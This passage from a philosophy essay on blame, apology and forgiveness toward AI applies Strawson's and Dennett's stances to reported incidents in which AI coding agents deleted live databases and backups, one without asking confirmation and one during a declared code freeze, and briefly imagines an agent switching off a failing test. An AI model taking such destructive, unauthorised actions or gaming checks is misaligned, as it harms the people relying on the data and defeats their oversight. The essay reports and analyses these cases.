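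The correlation in Joo's first study could therefore arise because people who were already inclined to blame the AI credited it with more of a mind. The same doubt applies to Stuart and Kneer's suggestion that people blamed the harmful robot less because they thought it knew less. Their questionnaire asked about blame before knowledge, so participants who wanted to blame a human instead may have rated the robot's knowledge lower to match.

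The best evidence of a psychological link between the stances comes from experiments that randomly assign participants to different descriptions of a machine's mind. Telling people that a robot knew about the harm increases their blame a good deal. Giving an AI a name and hobbies increases it slightly, though most of the blame still goes to the humans involved. Stuart and Kneer's participants blamed a robot less than an employee with much the same knowledge and desires, so people do not find it irresistible to blame whatever they see as an agent. The pull Dennett described seems to be real but weak, at least for blame that people express on a questionnaire about a machine that has never done anything to them.

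Even a strong link would not show that anyone ought to blame a machine. Stuart and Kneer admit that participants may be wrong about machines, but argue that because blame is social, a widespread mistake could eventually acquire moral and legal significance. They are right about the law, which already lets people sue companies. Strawson based responsibility on how people actually feel, but this does not commit him to saying that widespread blame is enough to make a machine responsible, because he also held that an excuse can make resentment inappropriate. A survey of how many people are angry with someone does not show whether that person has an excuse.

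## Is there a position between engagement and detachment?

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software mainly for car rental firms. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said that the agent ran into a problem during routine work and, "entirely on its own initiative", tried to fix it by wiping the database (Euronews, 2026). It did not ask for confirmation. A single command to Railway, which hosted the data, deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent apologised and listed the safety rules it had broken. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reported that the disruption lasted 30 hours, that Crane had since recovered the data, and that he was still "bullish" on the technology.

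In a similar incident nine months earlier, according to Fortune (2025), an agent made by Replit wiped a database with records on more than 1,200 executives while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which was supposed to prevent any changes. When he questioned the agent, it admitted what it had done.

### What Crane could learn from each stance

The physical stance is of little use here, since nobody reported a hardware fault. It might help with recovery, because deleted data can survive on a disk until something overwrites it.

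The design stance explains why one mistake did so much damage. The agent had enough access to delete everything, deleting the data also deleted the backups, and no confirmation from Crane was required. In a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane blamed "systemic failures" at two vendors for making the loss "not only possible but inevitable". He could predict such a loss without knowing why the agent erred, because any agent with that much access will destroy something if it makes enough mistakes.

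Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* observed that coding agents run on the same obsequious models as consumer chatbots. The design stance also suggests that this obsequiousness may explain the confession, in which case the agent might have confessed to almost anything.

From the intentional stance, the agent wanted to get past an obstacle and believed that deleting the database would do it. Someone who ascribes this goal to the agent will expect it to take other drastic shortcuts, such as switching off a test that keeps failing. The safety rules are harder to fit into this explanation. Like Otto in Stich's example, the agent could list exactly which rules applied, but the list does not show whether any of them affected its decision.

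None of this settles how Crane should feel. If he took the participant stance, he would resent the agent for treating his company's data as expendable. He would demand an explanation because it owed him one, and consider whether its apology was good enough to forgive it. If he took the objective stance, he would restrict the agent's access, move the backups out of its reach, and check its confession against the logs as he would any other output.

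Crane's own response combined engagement and detachment. He described the agent as a culprit by using "confessed", a word for people who have done wrong. But according to IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems*, he said that the deletion was not malicious and recommended ways to improve such agents. He could still have resented the agent, since people resent indifference as well as malice, but he directed his complaint at the vendors and treated the agent as a faulty product.

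### Anger that demands nothing

Several philosophers think people need a further stance for cases like this. In *Rage Against the Machine* (Blog of the APA, 2023), Elizabeth Cargile Williams describes being furious at a supermarket checkout that fails to register the weight of the shopping and then locks until an attendant rules out theft. Cargile Williams also feels manipulated by LinkedIn's notifications and is disturbed by how true ChatGPT can sound, as one might be by a con artist.

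Some of these feelings may be about people. The checkout reflects a retailer's worries about theft, so anger at the checkout may be anger at the retailer. But the makers of ChatGPT don't directly determine what it writes, so Cargile Williams thinks people are responding to the technology itself. Such machines express patterns of valuing that look like good will, ill will or indifference, even if there is no will behind them. Cargile Williams therefore suggests a stance in which appraisal and some personal involvement are appropriate but holding the machine fully responsible is not. The participant stance would be appropriate only if machines could reason with us and help shape the norms we hold each other to.

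Crane could easily take this attitude, finding the agent's conduct reckless and being appalled by it without thinking that the agent owed him anything. Such feelings fit badly into Strawson's division. He listed anger among the feelings that the objective stance excludes, but people get angry with machines every day.

But the attitude is best understood as the objective stance with a wider range of emotions, not as a third answer to Strawson's question. Cargile Williams compares it to the way people respond to art and video games. A critic can despise a novel for its callous tone without expecting the novel to change, and Shoemaker's disdain likewise doesn't depend on expecting its target to change. Cargile Williams at first denies machines only "full" responsibility, but ends the essay by saying that such feelings do not confer responsibility.

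Appraisal also requires a pattern of behavior. An engineer who deletes a database once in twenty years may just have had a bad day. Crane would need to know how often the model does such things before calling it reckless.

### Clever about means, silent about ends

Strasser and Wilby, in *The AI-Stance* (2023), start from cooperation instead of feelings. They argue that some work with machines is more than tool use but less than what two adults can do together. On the philosopher Donald Davidson's view of action, even intending to pour a cup of coffee requires a coherent network of beliefs, such as that coffee is a liquid. Strasser and Wilby reply that infants and some animals seem to act jointly with others without such a network. They therefore propose a category of minimal joint action, in which the partners may have very unequal abilities.

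Partners in a full joint action must share an aim, so two people making hollandaise sauce are not collaborating if one is doing it at gunpoint. Strasser and Wilby doubt that any existing machine can intend an end, because a designer or user always supplies the end. Their "AI-stance" therefore treats the machine as fully rational in choosing means but unable to compare or reconsider ends.

This gives Crane a useful warning. If the agent's only aim was to make an issue go away, deleting the database may have been an efficient way to do it. But Dennett's chess player already reasons this way about the computer, without expecting it to wonder whether winning is worthwhile. As a method of prediction, the AI-stance is the intentional stance applied to a system whose goals come from others.

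The moral side of the AI-stance is more distinctive. Strasser and Wilby say that the design stance lets us assign a machine only causal responsibility, while the full intentional stance risks making it a moral agent that we could blame or forgive, which seems senseless. They hope that with the AI-stance, people and machines could share moral responsibility within a limited domain. But they note that Dennett reserved ethical matters for his personal stance. If he was right, we can take the full intentional stance toward a machine without blaming it, and much of the reason for a new stance disappears.

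Strasser and Wilby also suggest that a human partner who is too slow to intervene may deserve a smaller share of responsibility. That seems fair to Crane, who could hardly have stopped a deletion that took nine seconds. But the agent need not be held responsible in his place, just as we can blame a driver less for a crash caused by brake failure without blaming the brakes.

An apprentice can be to blame for using the wrong tool on a job he did not choose, but the agent's choice of means is harder to judge apart from ends. The deletion was so bad because it sacrificed things Crane cared about far more than the task, and the agent could have seen this only by comparing his ends. If it could not make that comparison, as Strasser and Wilby believe, it was not accountable for its choice of means either. If it could, it was a more capable partner than the one they designed the AI-stance for.

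### Pretending to quarrel

Strawson wrote that if you see someone wholly objectively, you can "at most pretend to quarrel" with him. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, thinks that most conversation with chatbots is a kind of pretence. On his view, a chatbot's words are literally meaningless because nobody means anything by them, but we can use them as props in a game of make-believe. An object can be a prop even if it wasn't made to be one. If an actor stabs Caesar with a banana, for example, the audience imagines a dagger.

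Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. It played a psychotherapist called DOCTOR, mostly by repeating what people typed and asking them to say more. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. He concluded that such programs could induce "powerful delusional thinking" in normal people. Mallory doubts that she was deluded, because if she had believed she was talking to a new form of intelligent life, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night. He thinks she was more like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies, and that she wanted privacy while she typed about personal matters.

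Make-believe can also teach people about the real world. If someone says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, we imagine a boot and find the town. Crane could use the confession in the same way, by imagining that the agent was admitting to particular breaches and then looking for each of them in the logs.

The chatbot user Mallory describes believes what a detached person believes and imagines what an engaged person would feel. This is a combination of Strawson's two stances, with engagement confined to the imagination, rather than a third stance. The role-play view of chatbots allows for the same combination. The user's pretence differs from the kind Strawson mentioned, in which a father stages an argument with a toddler for the child's benefit, because the user plays along for her own benefit.

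The make-believe works less well when the damage is real. A theatregoer can hate Iago, but he does her no actual harm. The agent's apology may be part of a fiction, but the rental firms that relied on PocketOS had a real problem, and a fictional character cannot be to blame for it.

Some users also seem to do more than pretend. For *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*, De Ruiter (2026) interviewed eleven people twice about AI companions they considered important in their lives. Six used Replika, a companion app, and five used ChatGPT. A woman she calls Lisa felt guilty when she ordered ChatGPT to summarise articles and didn't use one of her limited messages to thank it. Lisa then reminded herself that it was "just me imagining she will feel bad". De Ruiter thinks this guilt goes deeper than make-believe, though people can also feel guilty about how they treat video game characters.

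Chloe is a better example. When her companion wrote something hurtful, she asked whether it really saw her that way, though she could have pressed a button to get a different reply. She seems to have wanted an answer from it, since someone who was only playing would more likely have pressed the button.

Other participants moved toward detachment. Georgia gets angry when her companion tells her untrue things, then blames herself for forgetting what it is. Sabrina says she is more forgiving of ChatGPT's memory lapses than of her husband's, because she attributes them to how OpenAI designed it. De Ruiter points out that Sabrina is exempting ChatGPT rather than forgiving it, since forgiveness requires believing that the other did wrong.

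De Ruiter uses the philosopher Don Ihde's term "quasi-other" for a technology that seems to have a character of its own until it malfunctions. But her interviews give more evidence of people moving between Strawson's stances than of a stable position between them. The interviews cannot show how common such shifts are, because all eleven participants were volunteers who valued their AI companions.

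Parents of small children also move between the stances, but they have a reason to, because their indignation can teach a child something. *Find the Gap* (2024) notes that a victim's indignation can likewise move an adult to prevent a harm from being repeated, even if he could not have prevented it the first time, but that machines are not receptive to people's moral emotions. An angry message may change what an AI agent does next, but a calm instruction might work just as well.

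### Did the agent apologise?

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, in *Chatbot apologies* (2025), compare such messages with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, the most significant kind. The table applies six of Smith's twelve features of such an apology to a coding agent like Crane's.

| Feature of a categorical apology | Could a coding agent's message have it? |
|---|---|
| It acknowledges the facts | Yes, and the user can check them against the logs |
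| It identifies the principles that make the harm wrong | Partly. Crane's agent listed safety rules, which may not be moral principles |
| It reaches the victim | Yes |
| It comes from the party responsible | Only if the agent can be responsible, which is in dispute |
| It commits the party to reform | Only if something carries over to later sessions |
| It comes with sorrow or guilt | Nobody has good evidence that it does |

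Smith treats his list of features as an ideal, so a message can lack several of them and still be an apology. Magnus and colleagues therefore need further arguments to show that chatbots cannot apologise. One is that chatbots have no beliefs or intentions, which Frankish, for example, would dispute. Another is that apologising repairs a relationship between parties who recognise each other as moral agents and can choose to change.

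Their best evidence is how readily chatbots apologise. They opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by saying that one of its earlier answers had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was "really sorry" and wanted to help put things right, although nothing in the conversation showed that it had given such an answer. A person who apologised to everyone who complained might be polite, but his apologies would mean little.

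Magnus and colleagues conclude that even an elaborate chatbot apology is at most a rote one, like a bank's recorded apology for keeping callers on hold. But the PocketOS message identified the rules that had just been broken, which a recording can't do. It was more like an incident report, which can be valuable whether or not its author is sorry.

They also deny that make-believe can rescue these apologies. You can pretend that Siri is telling you when a film starts and still get to the cinema on time, but if you pretend that a chatbot is remorseful, you learn only about an imaginary character. Magnus and colleagues allow for one exception. Users could learn something about the world from a system that apologised more profusely for worse mistakes and didn't apologise when it had made none. Developers could try to build such a system, but they have a reason to make every apology sound heartfelt,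 since research suggests that users prefer apologies with empathy and explanatory detail.

### Whom can the victim forgive?

An apology or an excuse can change how a victim feels about the person who hurt her. Rebera argues in *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* (2024) that adjusting our reactive attitudes in this way is an important part of making sense of a harm, and that AI agents can disrupt it. In De Ruiter's summary of his example, a self-driving car hits someone, and the victim looks for a driver to be angry with but finds none. The car chose to hit her but seems the wrong kind of thing to resent, while its designers only allowed the accident to happen.

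Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Hidden Risks*, call the result hermeneutic harm, the pain of being unable for a long time to make sense of something that happened. It comes on top of the original injury, as trauma may follow a mugging. It also occurs without AI, and as an example they quote Babalwa Mhlauli, whose father was murdered in apartheid South Africa: "We do want to forgive, but we don't know whom to forgive."

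Better explanations would prevent some of this harm. Rebera and colleagues imagine a business owner whose bank uses an AI system to refuse her a loan, then sends her a huge data file she cannot read. In another version, a bank manager invites her in, goes through the application with her and answers her objections. She may still think the criteria are unfair, but she can accept what happened, partly because someone has treated her with respect.

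In other cases, even a perfect explanation is not enough for a victim to accept what happened. A pedestrian might understand that a self-driving car hit her because it calculated that braking would cause a pile-up, and predict that it would do the same again, but still be unable to accept that a machine had weighed her safety against the risk of a pile-up. Rebera and colleagues say in a footnote that they adopt Dennett's intentional stance when they describe such systems as deciding. The stance works for predicting the car's behavior, but it is also part of the victim's difficulty, because it lets her resent the collision as a choice without giving her a suitable target for that resentment.

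Their AI examples are imaginary, so they show how hermeneutic harm could arise but not how often it does. Crane seems to have avoided this harm. Within a day, he had an account of what went wrong and who was at fault, and he later got his data back. The woman whose agent deleted the only pictures of her late father is more at risk. The agent's apology invites her to forgive it, and then a friend tells her that nobody has apologised.

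She might do better to take the objective stance and keep it. Rebera and colleagues accept that calling a harm bad luck can be enough to make sense of it, and calling it a malfunction could be enough too. That is easier with a broken hard drive than with an agent that discusses its reasons.

### Who is left to blame?

Even if Tollon is right that people should take the objective stance toward AI, Crane can still be angry with people, including those at the different companies that supplied the model, the coding tool and the hosting. He could also blame himself. One reader of his post asked who would give an agent enough control to delete vital data and all its backups.

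Philosophers have worried about responsibility gaps, in which an AI system does harm and no human had enough control to deserve blame. Ordinary people seem less troubled by them. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports an experiment in the United States, Japan and Germany. In all three countries, people were willing to hold humans responsible for harm done by AI under their supervision. This doesn't show that those humans deserved to be held responsible, so each of them still needs a chance to answer the accusation.

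The usual excuses apply to the companies. If a company could not have foreseen that one command would delete both the data and the backups, its customers have less to resent. If it knew and still advertised its product as safe, it showed the kind of disregard that people resent. Ignorance was a weaker excuse in April 2026 than a year earlier, because a coding agent had already deleted Lemkin's database during a code freeze. It also matters little that the companies only allowed the deletion, since a tenant can resent a landlord just for ignoring a rotten staircase.

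A company can also give the apology that its product cannot. Someone authorized to speak for the company can admit the fault, explain it and promise a change, and customers can complain if the company doesn't keep its promise.

People can correct the system without blaming it. The companies can make agents ask before deleting anything, store backups where an agent cannot reach them, and retrain the model. Crane can limit the next agent's access.

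Some anger at the agent may remain. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2019) argues that an urge to punish cannot justify punishment when a robot has caused harm and nobody can properly be blamed. The paper recommends taking responsibility for the urge, for instance by planning what to do when it comes. Crane might decide that whenever he wants to shout at an agent, he will first revoke its access and save the log.

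The detached view may disappoint the woman, because it leaves her with no one to forgive for the deletion itself. It may also give her some comfort, because on that view nobody who understood what the pictures meant to her decided they weren't worth checking.
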